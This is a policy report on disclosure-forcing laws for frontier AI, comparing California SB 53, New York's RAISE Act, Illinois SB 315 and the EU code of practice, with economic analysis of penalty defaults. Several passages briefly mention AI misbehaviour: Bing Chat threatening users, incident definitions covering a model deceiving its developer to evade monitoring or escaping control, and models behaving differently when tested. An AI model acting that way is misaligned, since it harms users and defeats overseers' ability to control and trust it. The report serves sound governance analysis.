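# Designing AI Rules That Force Disclosure of Risk Information

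## What a disclosure-forcing rule is and why AI laws use one

A disclosure-forcing rule is a legal rule whose main purpose is to make someone produce or reveal information. Legal scholars usually call such rules "information-forcing". Annie Brett's *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* (2024) dates the modern American form of the technique to the 1930s, when the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, began to rely on it. Two well-known environmental examples followed in 1986. Congress required companies to report their releases of certain toxic chemicals in what became the Toxics Release Inventory, and California voters adopted Proposition 65, which requires businesses to warn people they expose to chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm.

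In September 2025 California applied the technique to AI in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. The act requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to publish accounts of how they handle catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to the state. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws.

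### What developers know, and what nobody knows

The case for such laws starts with what AI companies know about their models that outsiders don't. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026), a scientific survey guided by more than 100 experts, developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems arose during development and how the model did on internal tests. Outsiders mostly lack this information and can't easily get it. A state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, which is too much for independent replication, and the leading companies have internal systems more capable than their public ones.

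The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on what they make public, gives a rough measure of the gap. In 2024 the average score was 34% for training data, 31% for measures to reduce risk and 15% for the effects of models once in use. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, cite those figures as grounds for new disclosure duties. (The scores predate SB 53, so they describe what companies volunteered.)

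But companies don't have all the important information either. Tests before release often fail to predict how a model will behave in use, a problem that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evaluation gap. In one study it describes, researchers tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on standard benchmarks as their more reliable counterparts. A developer that had run only the benchmarks could have answered all of a regulator's questions truthfully without revealing the problem.

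### Three aims that drafters confuse

"Transparency" can mean different things in a bill. A drafter may want a firm to reveal what it already knows, find out what it doesn't know, or behave better. Each goal requires different wording, and a rule can achieve one without achieving the others.

The simplest thing such a rule can do is make a company reveal what it already knows. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that sometimes turned aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problem. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) criticizes the company for never publishing a report on the choices that had led to it, which other researchers could have learned from. In a more serious case from the oil industry, Bommasani and colleagues recount that ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future global warming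 with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company told the public that such projections were uncertain. Both companies had information that a disclosure rule could have required them to share.

Getting firms to investigate risks is harder than getting them to disclose what they already know, because a duty to publish test results does not require anyone to run a test. It may even discourage testing, since a firm that runs no tests has no results to disclose. The rule therefore has to require investigation or leave firms worse off if they don't investigate, for instance through a penalty default (a harsh rule that applies unless the firm provides the evidence).

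Drafters tend to promise too much about how disclosure will change conduct. The Toxics Release Inventory became famous because the Environmental Protection Agency reported that releases fell 44% after disclosure became compulsory. Brett reviews the later studies and finds that most of the apparent decline consisted of "paper changes", such as firms shifting releases from their own sites to other companies with no net fall in the waste they generated. She allows that some firms did change course early on, apparently because they had to add up pollutants that nobody had tracked before.

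Disclosure worked better for drinking water. Since amendments that Congress passed in 1996, US water suppliers have had to send customers a yearly report on water quality. The public found the reports "confusing, misleading, and alarming", according to the agency's own review. Yet a 2008 study by Bennear and Olmstead found that suppliers cut their violations by as much as 40%. Brett suspects that suppliers improved either because they feared an outcry or because they had to monitor properly and so caught problems sooner. If monitoring was the cause, the rule worked by making suppliers look for problems, and it hardly mattered whether customers understood the reports.

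### Two definitions

Legal scholars disagree about which rules belong in the category at all. Karkkainen (2006), in *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation*, applies the label to rules that impose harsh terms and let a firm escape them by satisfying the regulator some other way. To get out, the firm tends to disclose what it holds. Often it must also produce information that did not exist before, and where the harsh terms take effect on a future date, it has a reason to design and carry out a better plan in the meantime. (The three aims above follow these three effects.)

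His model case is Proposition 65, which requires a business to warn people about an exposure unless it can show that the exposure poses no significant risk. For carcinogens, the regulations set that threshold at one extra case of cancer per 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime. The business therefore has to produce the risk data, whereas US law usually presumes that a chemical release is permissible until a regulator rules otherwise.

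Brett uses a much narrower definition, under which an information-forcing rule requires the generation and disclosure of information but imposes no further regulatory burden based on what the information shows. The Toxics Release Inventory fits this definition, but a permit application does not, because the agency uses its contents to make a decision.

The choice of definition affects how well disclosure rules seem to have worked. Brett concludes that they largely fail, and that the exceptions succeed because of legal consequences. She attributes Proposition 65's success to lawsuits, and success with federal agencies to their wish to avoid a long and costly environmental impact statement. But her definition treats rules with such consequences as marginal cases. To learn how to get information out of companies, we need to compare rules that have legal consequences with rules that don't, so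 this report uses "disclosure-forcing rule" in Karkkainen's wider sense from here on. That sense includes approval gates, which ban the sale of a product until the seller has filed the required evidence.

### The evidence dilemma and "trust but verify"

A legislature that fears catastrophe may settle for requiring information partly because of what AI policy writers call the evidence dilemma. AI develops faster than evidence about its risks accumulates. If legislators act early, on thin evidence, their measures may be useless or harmful, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may happen first.

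In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have prohibited developers from deploying models that failed defined safety tests. He called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Casper and colleagues think this kind of demand is self-defeating when pressed too far, because waiting does not produce evidence when the companies that hold it choose what to release and some harms are much harder to measure than others. They compare it to an argument from 1965, when a cancer doctor urged Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They conclude that if policy is to rest on evidence, regulation should begin by making people look for it.

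This comes strikingly close to the position of the people they criticise. A 2024 article they criticise, with Rishi Bommasani as first author, argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policy. Bommasani then became a lead writer of the California report, which Newsom had requested in the month of the veto and which recommends several kinds of "evidence-generating policy". A duty to disclose commits a government to fairly little, so people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still support one.

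Bommasani and colleagues summarize their approach as "trust but verify". Developers understand their technology better than any agency does, so they are well placed to describe its risks. But tobacco and oil companies also understood their products, and they misled the public about them. Bommasani and colleagues therefore pair disclosure with outside assessment and whistleblower protection, and warn that transparency alone is often not enough.

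In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published a long guide to putting this into practice. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) presents SB 53 as the slogan turned into law: companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies have the power to check. It treats the law as a first step and says California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

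The guide is closer to an account by the approach's designers than to an outside assessment, though that doesn't make its analysis wrong. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both the guide and the California report. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the California report, belonged to the Carnegie writing group and now works at Anthropic, a frontier developer. Michael Chen, another of the writers, has moved to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports under SB 53. Dean Ball, of the advisory group, is now at OpenAI. Carnegie notes that Cuéllar, Chen and Ball did the work before they moved.

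The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is more critical of the "verify" half. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), it objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. The two descriptions are compatible, because officials can have the power to check a claim without any routine that requires them to do it.

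### Does disclosure take the place of real limits?

According to Brett, the largest objection to disclosure rules is that they crowd out stronger ones. Disclosure rules pass because they are cheap and industry tolerates them. Politicians and the public then think the problem has been dealt with, and the pressure for anything stricter fades.

*California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026), an essay from Stanford Law School, criticizes SB 53 for requiring companies to describe what they do without requiring them to prove that it works. The law sets no standard for an adequate risk assessment, and a developer may deploy a model that fails the developer's own safety tests. According to the essay, such a law would not have prevented Chernobyl, though it would have created the appearance of oversight. Newsom himself said the bill "does a little, not enough".

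This is hard to dispute as a description of SB 53. It is less clear that disclosure displaced anything, because that would require a limit that legislators would otherwise have passed. In California, the governor vetoed the limits first, and the disclosure law came a year later. The national mood had also shifted. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, but that the federal government has since opposed state efforts to regulate frontier AI. In 2025, the realistic alternative to SB 53 was probably no law.

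Forecasts conflict on whether weak disclosure laws lead to stricter ones. Brett holds that they generally do not, although by her own account the chemicals listed under Proposition 65 led directly to new state and federal regulation. The Reason Foundation, which favours light regulation, warns in *California's AI law works by staying narrow* that if the reports under SB 53 decline into routine filings, the disappointment could push legislators toward heavier tools. There is no record from AI that would settle the question. Much depends on whether the filings contain useful information, which a drafter can influence.

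### Telling usable evidence from boilerplate

Usable evidence is disclosed information that is new, specific to the product, checkable by others and able to change a decision. A rule can yield exact figures without producing usable evidence, as the Toxics Release Inventory did. Companies reported the quantity of each chemical they released but not how poisonous the chemicals were relative to one another, so neighbours could not tell from the figures whether to worry. Checking was also weak, and early studies found that actual releases could be up to 2.5 times the reported amounts.

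Boilerplate is text so general that it could move unchanged into another company's filing. The test is almost mechanical. Swap the company's name for a competitor's and see whether the sentence has become false. Take this invented example:

> We are committed to safety and rigorously evaluate our models for catastrophic risks, using industry-leading methods, before we release them.

Any frontier developer could sign that, and no reader could act on it. Now a second invention:

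> In March, an outside laboratory tested Model K with its refusal training removed. The model completed 11 of 40 network-intrusion tasks, compared with 4 for Model J. We delay release if a model completes 15 or more. The laboratory holds the transcripts.

This statement would be false if a competitor published it under its own name. It gives outsiders a new result about one identifiable model, and an auditor would know whom to contact. It could also change a decision. The score has nearly tripled in one generation and is four tasks below the company's own limit, so a regulator has reason to ask about the next model now, before the company has finished training it.

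A disclosure can pass the boilerplate test and still be useless. "Our safety committee met eleven times last year" may be true of only one company, but nobody would act differently if the number were nine. An admission of ignorance, on the other hand, can be excellent evidence. "We have not tested whether Model K behaves differently when it recognises a test" is short and embarrassing, and a regulator who reads it knows exactly what to ask for.

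## The disclosure duties now in force for frontier AI

Four sets of rules require frontier developers to disclose information about catastrophic risk, but only two have taken effect as of early December 2026. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) both take effect on 1 January 2027, although the Illinois law's two most demanding duties do not apply until 2028.

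A law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), traces the three state laws to a single template. Illinois legislators approved their version by 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Because most of the wording in the three laws is identical, the differences show drafters what effect changing a few words can have.

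The EU's AI Act sets broad duties, and a voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. Companies that don't sign the code must show compliance by other means. The code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers specific to the most advanced capabilities.

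### Who has to disclose

The state acts define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must provide a basic report at release and another report after an incident. Large developers must also publish a framework, provide summaries of their risk assessments and make regular filings about internal use.

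The main penalties in all three acts apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trained a frontier model and hid a fatal incident would therefore break the law without facing a fine under it. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold very little would count as small.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie paper, that regulation should be triggered by the company and cover those that spend very large sums on AI research and development, much as governments supervise banks as institutions. They considered training compute a poor and worsening proxy for danger, because developers now get much of a model's capability in other ways, such as letting it compute for longer when it answers. They also argued that much of the risk comes from what a company does apart from any one release,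 such as how it guards its models and uses them in its own research.

State laws have partly moved away from compute thresholds. New York's amendment of March 2026 replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with a revenue-based one, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. But revenue doesn't measure research spending, and a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations still determines who counts as a frontier developer.

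Newsom raised the main objection to aiming at the biggest companies before Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper, when he vetoed SB 1047 and warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". That worry grew in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reportedly cost only $6 million. To catch such models, an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled ones (small models trained on the output of larger ones). New York dropped that provision, and CSIS doubts that it would have worked for long, since developers might reach the same result by another technique. In SB 53's findings, California's legislature acknowledges that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law.

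The European Union also bases its duties on the model, but its threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American one. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, can also designate a model below that threshold. This power addresses Newsom's worry better than a compute or revenue test does, because it can cover a small developer with a dangerous specialised model, who may hold information that nobody else has.

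The European threshold has the opposite weakness. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter assumed it would bind 5 to 15 companies, and they warned that hundreds of models may cross the threshold within a few years. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted about fifteen models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ in May 2026 and only three above 10²⁶. Outsiders have to estimate training compute because the report that SB 53 requires at release need not state it.

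### The published framework

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, listed in the act's text as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). They include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards applied in response, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risks of internal use. The developer must review the framework yearly and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

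California's law requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York's, in the text published by the State Senate, requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A company that never hires outside testers could truthfully write in California that it approaches outside testing case by case, but that answer would be harder to defend in New York.

ARI criticizes SB 53 but credits it with holding developers to their own commitments. This also gives companies a reason to word those commitments cautiously, because they can breach only what they have promised.

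The European code requires more disclosure than California does, primarily to the AI Office. A signatory's framework must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its models have not reached, and estimate when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far. The signatory must send the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it, and publish a summary where necessary. In California, the company must publish the framework itself, with redactions, and has no duty to send the state a fuller copy.

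### The report at release

Every frontier developer in the three states must publish a transparency report before or at release. The basic report needs only a website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and other steps they took under the framework. Developers can meet the requirement with a system card that contains all this.

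Illinois also requires the risk summaries in machine-readable form, "to facilitate verification of model claims". From 2027, the state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires companies to summarise assessments conducted under their frameworks, but it does not require a framework until 2028. This gap will matter little in practice, because California already requires the same companies to have a framework.

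The European equivalent, the Model Report, goes to the AI Office by the time the model reaches the market. It must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also contain all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. These samples make the report much more useful as evidence than a summary, because an official can read them and judge the score independently.

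A company acting in good faith may file the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim report. It must normally send an update every six months for its most capable models.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

A report published at release doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally. The states therefore require large developers to send officials a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" every three months. The summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services in California, a new office inside the Department of Financial Services in New York, and the state's emergency management agency in Illinois.

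The word "any" weakens this duty, because a company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. The framework adds some pressure to make assessments, because it must describe how the company assesses internal-use risk, and the company must follow it. But the company writes the framework and could promise to assess rarely.

California also lets the developer replace the quarterly schedule with another "reasonable" one by notifying the state in writing, while New York and Illinois require the agency's agreement.

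All three states exempt the summaries from public-records requests, although New York's exemption cites the wrong section. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) creates the duty, but its exemption refers to internal-use reports under section 1421, which covers the published documents. A drafter who borrows the New York text should correct the reference.

The European code has companies report internal use in the Model Report rather than in a separate filing. The report must describe how the company has used the model, including to build or test other models, and outline plans for developing it over the next six months. Because the report is due when the model goes on sale, companies can submit it long after they began using the model internally.

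### What counts as an incident

The three state acts define a "critical safety incident" in almost identical words, with four branches. Three of them require that harm has already happened:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
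- The developer loses control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury".

The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the controls or monitoring meant to restrain it. No one needs to have been harmed, but the behaviour must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The company is the first to judge whether the behaviour qualifies.

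A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

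If thieves copied the weights of a company's best model and nobody was hurt, the company would owe no incident report in California, New York or Illinois, even though the theft might be its most important event of the year. In the European Union, the theft would count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which a signatory must report within five days.

SB 53's whistleblower chapter also contains a broader definition, under which theft of weights counts if it causes property damage. That definition only helps determine which employees the chapter protects and does not expand the company's duty to report.

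The states' deadlines for reporting incidents differ less in length than in what starts the clock. California allows 15 days from "discovering" an incident, so a company that is still investigating can argue that it has not discovered one yet. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has learned enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, which makes delay harder to excuse. (CSIS lists Illinois at 15 days, but the act sets 72 hours.) In all three states, developers have 24 hours to warn an appropriate authority, such as the police, of an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

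The European code gives a company two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to trigger the duty.

The content of incident reports also differs. The states require the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. Under the code, reports cover the chain of events, an analysis of the root cause and any related pattern of near misses. Updates are due at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution. The Commission issued a standard form in November 2025 (MLex, 2025).

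State officials keep the individual reports confidential and publish anonymised totals each year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

### Audits

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor with no financial interest in the company and give the auditor unredacted access to all reasonably necessary material. The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied with its framework and disclosure duties. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Under the act, even state officials are entitled only to a redacted version.

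California and New York require large developers to describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their assessments. Neither state requires an audit, and a developer may lawfully report that no outside evaluators took part.

The European code calls for outside evaluators to test the model itself, which is separate from checking a company's compliance. CSIS notes that a company is exempt if its model is comparable to one already considered safe enough, or if it cannot find suitable experts. Industry objected that even with these exemptions, the requirement went beyond the AI Act. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who chaired one of the drafting groups, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

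### Redactions and fines

The state acts allow a company to redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original for five years. SB 53 does not set up a routine for officials to inspect the original. Under the European code, only national security law justifies redacting the Model Report that goes to the AI Office.

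California caps fines at $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois set the same cap for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only a state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. *Article 101* allows the European Commission to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $10 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to $300 million, compared with $1 million for one violation in California. The Commission can also fine companies for giving incomplete or misleading answers to its requests for information.

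New York and Illinois also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers names, addresses, major owners and contacts but no evidence about safety, so this is a registration duty, although it resembles an approval requirement. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
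|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 2028 | August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
| Compute threshold | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁵, or by designation |
| Framework (large developers in the states) | Public; changes within 30 days | Public, "in detail"; changes within 30 days | Public; changes within 30 days | AI Office within 5 business days; public summary where necessary |
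| Report at release | Public, by release | Public, by release | Public, by release; risk summaries machine-readable | AI Office, by market entry |
| Internal-use risk (large developers) | Emergency Services, every 3 months or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Financial Services office, every 3 months or as agreed | Emergency management agency, every 3 months or as agreed | No separate filing |
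| Incident report | Emergency Services, 15 days from discovery | Financial Services office, 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and attorney general, 72 hours from reasonable belief | AI Office and national authorities, 2 to 15 days |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate tier |
| Yearly compliance audit | None | None | Yes; redacted report public within 30 days | None; outside model testing with exceptions |
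| Redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other law | Same | Same | Model Report: national security law only |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### What California took out

According to CSIS, legislators added a duty to retain outside evaluators to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York had already removed a similar requirement from RAISE after fierce opposition. CSIS attributes the weakness of such clauses to pressure from industry.

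California's drafters also abandoned a plan for the attorney general to alert the legislature if smaller developers came to pose substantial catastrophic risk. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the act's definitions each year. The drafters also dropped the higher fines and public reports on internal use that were in earlier drafts. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the main rewriting came in the Assembly amendments of 5 September 2025.

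The act gives a reason for the secrecy but not for the smaller fines or the missing audit. Its closing section states that publishing incident reports, internal-use assessments or employees' reports could endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident. This is a fair reason to withhold some details, but it does not explain why the public should get no summary of internal-use risk. The Illinois House voted unanimously for audits the following year, which suggests that the politics had changed.

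### Federal bills and pre-emption

As of early December 2026, no federal statute has replaced these state laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation but dropped it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override state laws.

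In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it would impose transparency and incident-reporting duties like those of SB 53 and RAISE, require regular outside audits, and authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. The same month, OpenAI published a blueprint that the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) summarises as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the recent state laws, including Illinois's, into federal law and then pre-empt the states. An executive order issued the same week set up only a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to models before release.

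The effect of pre-emption depends on which state's law Congress copies. A federal version of SB 53 that displaced the other states' laws would abolish the country's only compulsory compliance audit before any audits had begun. It would also lengthen the deadline for incident reports in New York and Illinois from 72 hours to 15 days.

The state laws already allow for a federal standard. California and New York may accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports, though New York would still require copies of the reports. Illinois will accept a federal regime in place of its whole act only if that regime requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in the act.

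## Making silence and ignorance cost more than disclosure

Whether Congress or the states write the American rule, its drafters must decide what happens to a developer that reports nothing because it has found out nothing. The three state laws do not require such a developer to provide the quarterly summaries of internal-use risk. Leaving the matter out of a statute also decides it, because the developer then faces no consequence for its silence. Contract law has the same problem, since no contract covers every case, as FindLaw's reference chapter on the subject points out, and a court always needs some rule for the cases the parties left out.

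### Why firms might disclose anyway

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981 that firms will disclose without any law. Suppose five companies sell similar machines, which cause each buyer an average of $10, $20, $30, $40 and $50 of harm. Each company knows its own figure, while buyers know only the range. If nobody discloses, buyers assume $30. That overstates the harm from the two safest machines, so their makers publish their figures. The three machines left average $40, so the $30 company publishes too. The average among the silent companies rises to $45, and the $40 company publishes. Only the worst company is left, and buyers can work out its figure from its silence. Economists call this unravelling.

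Market pressure to disclose depends on conditions that often fail. Each company has to know how dangerous its product is and be able to prove it, for instance by having a respected outside body vouch for its test results. Buyers have to notice silence and assume the worst. They also have to care about the harm, as they would if it fell on them, but frontier AI laws deal largely with harm to strangers. A business choosing between two coding assistants has little reason to pay more for the one less likely to help somebody else build a weapon, so neither developer gains much by publishing.

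Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, dropped the assumption that firms know their own risks. In their model a firm learns how harmful its product is only if it pays to find out, and buyers can't tell a firm that never looked from a firm that looked and is hiding the answer. The harm *H* that buyers expect from a silent firm then satisfies

*H* = *q* × *m* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

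where *q* is the share of silent firms that don't know their own risk, *m* is the average harm across all products, and *b* is the average among products at least as harmful as *H*.

In the machine example, suppose that many companies are spread evenly over the five levels of harm and that half of those at each level have never tested. The untested companies stay silent because they have nothing to report. If the companies that know their figure is $40 or $50 also stay silent, about 71% of the silent companies are untested, and buyers expect 0.71 × 30 + 0.29 × 45, or about $34 of harm, from any silent company. That estimate is lower than the true figure for the $40 and $50 companies, so they stay silent and the unravelling stops. This puts the untested companies at a disadvantage, because buyers treat their machines as slightly worse than they probably are.

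AI developers' low scores on the transparency index in 2024 are about what this model predicts. Many developers could plausibly say that nobody had measured a given risk, and customers could not tell whether that was true.

### The miller's crankshaft

The law can punish silence if buyers don't. The standard example is *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case of 1854 in which a miller sued a carrier for profits lost because a replacement crankshaft arrived late. The court refused to award them, holding that a carrier owed compensation for unusual losses only if it had known of the special circumstances that might cause them.

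As Karkkainen recounts, the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner used this case as their main example when they coined the term "penalty default" in 1989. A miller whose whole business depends on one parcel would prefer a rule that made carriers pay for every loss. The miller could then say nothing and leave the carrier with a risk it didn't know about. Under the *Hadley* rule, a miller who says nothing bears the loss. Because millers in this position dislike that rule, they have a reason to mention the idle mill and ask for more protection. The carrier can then take more care or charge more.

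Critics soon doubted that such rules were common or could work. Ayres and Gertner had assumed that the damage from a broken contract is certain, but it is a matter of chance. Adler (1999) argued in *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale* that, because of this uncertainty, people with something to hide may accept the harsh default and say nothing. Ayres and Gertner replied that such silence need not be common, and Adler agreed in *Hadley reprise*.

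In 2006 the law professor Eric Posner went further and called the penalty default "a theoretical curiosity that has no existence in contract doctrine". Ayres answered Posner and another critic, the economist Eric Maskin, in the same *Florida State University Law Review* symposium (Volume 33, Number 3) with "Ya-Huh: There Are and Should Be Penalty Defaults".

Schwartz and Scott (2016) also concluded that efficient penalty defaults are a "null set", arguing that drafters can't know enough to write one. In their shipping example, suppose that full compensation is worth 50 more to the miller than ordinary compensation, that the carrier charges 20 more for it, and that negotiating special terms costs 10. The miller speaks up because the extra 50 in value exceeds the total cost of 30. If negotiating costs 35, the miller keeps quiet and the carrier learns nothing. In some markets, a default of full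 compensation works better, because ordinary customers may ask for a cheaper service and the carrier can then infer that the remaining customers are the unusual ones. A drafter who doesn't know the prices, the values and the cost of negotiating can't tell which default will lead people to disclose information.

This is a strong objection to designing ideal contract law in the abstract. A legislator who wants safety data has an easier job, because the default only has to be unpleasant enough that a firm with acceptable results would rather publish them. Choosing such a default still takes some knowledge of the sums involved.

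Boardman (2013), in *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law*, found a penalty default that courts do use and concluded that it works badly. Courts read ambiguous wording in an insurance policy against the insurer, and many judges mean this as a punishment that will make insurers write more clearly. But policyholders are hard to inform, and some end up understanding their policies less well than before. Insurers have little reason to escape the penalty as long as it applies equally to their competitors and customers ultimately pay for it.

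AI rules should therefore penalize companies that stay silent and spare rivals that disclose, because a cost that every developer bears gets passed on to customers in the price. Boardman also thinks that a penalty default would work better if it aimed to inform courts instead of consumers, and the same is probably true of risk assessments that few customers could understand.

### Threats with a date attached

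Ayres and John Braithwaite suggested in 1992 that regulators could use penalty defaults, but they left the idea largely undeveloped. Karkkainen developed it using cases from American environmental law, which show what makes the threat of a penalty default believable.

The clearest success is a "statutory hammer", a harsh rule that takes effect on a set date unless somebody acts first. By 1984 the Environmental Protection Agency had spent a decade failing to write standards for hazardous waste disposal. Congress then banned land disposal of listed categories of waste from specified dates, unless the waste had been treated to standards the agency had yet to write. If the agency missed a date, companies would have no legal way to dispose of that waste on land. The agency met every deadline. Waste companies might have stalled an ordinary rule, but they had good reason to supply the data officials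 needed to finish this one.

The Clean Water Act required states to set pollution limits for their dirtiest waters, and the Environmental Protection Agency had to step in if they didn't. Because the statute had no firm deadlines, the states and the agency largely ignored this duty until citizens began to sue in the late 1980s.

The consequence of missing a deadline also matters. Under some permit laws, an application succeeds automatically if officials don't decide in time, so an overworked agency can let it through by doing nothing. Under the Clean Air Act, a state that fails to produce an acceptable plan gets a federal one. Most states did write plans, but critics doubted that the EPA had the staff or money to impose federal plans if many states refused to write their own. The ban on land disposal, by contrast, would have taken effect without further action from officials.

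The disclosure statement that New York and Illinois will require before deployment takes roughly this form, but it contains no evidence about safety. At $1,000 a day, the penalty for going without one would take 82 years to reach $30 million.

Drafters could use the same device to obtain evidence. A statute might require any developer that has not filed its dangerous-capability results by the release date to treat the model as having reached the highest risk tier in the developer's own framework and apply that tier's safeguards. Officials would not have to prove that the model was dangerous. But developers write these frameworks, and the rule would give them a new reason to make the top tier's safeguards mild.

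### One firm's arithmetic

An invented example helps show how large the cost of silence has to be. A firm about to sell a new product can run a test that costs $2 million and has a 20% chance of a bad result. Publishing a bad result would cost the firm $50 million in lost customers, lawsuits and damage to its other products. For simplicity, a good result brings in nothing extra.

Suppose first that the law requires the firm to publish what it knows. Testing then costs an average of 2 + 0.2 × 50 = 12, while not testing costs nothing. The firm therefore doesn't test, and this is legal.

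If officials catch one offender in ten, a fine of 1, California's maximum, for having no results adds 0.1 to the average cost of ignorance. The test costs 2, so the firm still won't run it, even if it plans to hide a bad result. A European fine of 300 could change this, since it would cost 30 on average at the same odds.

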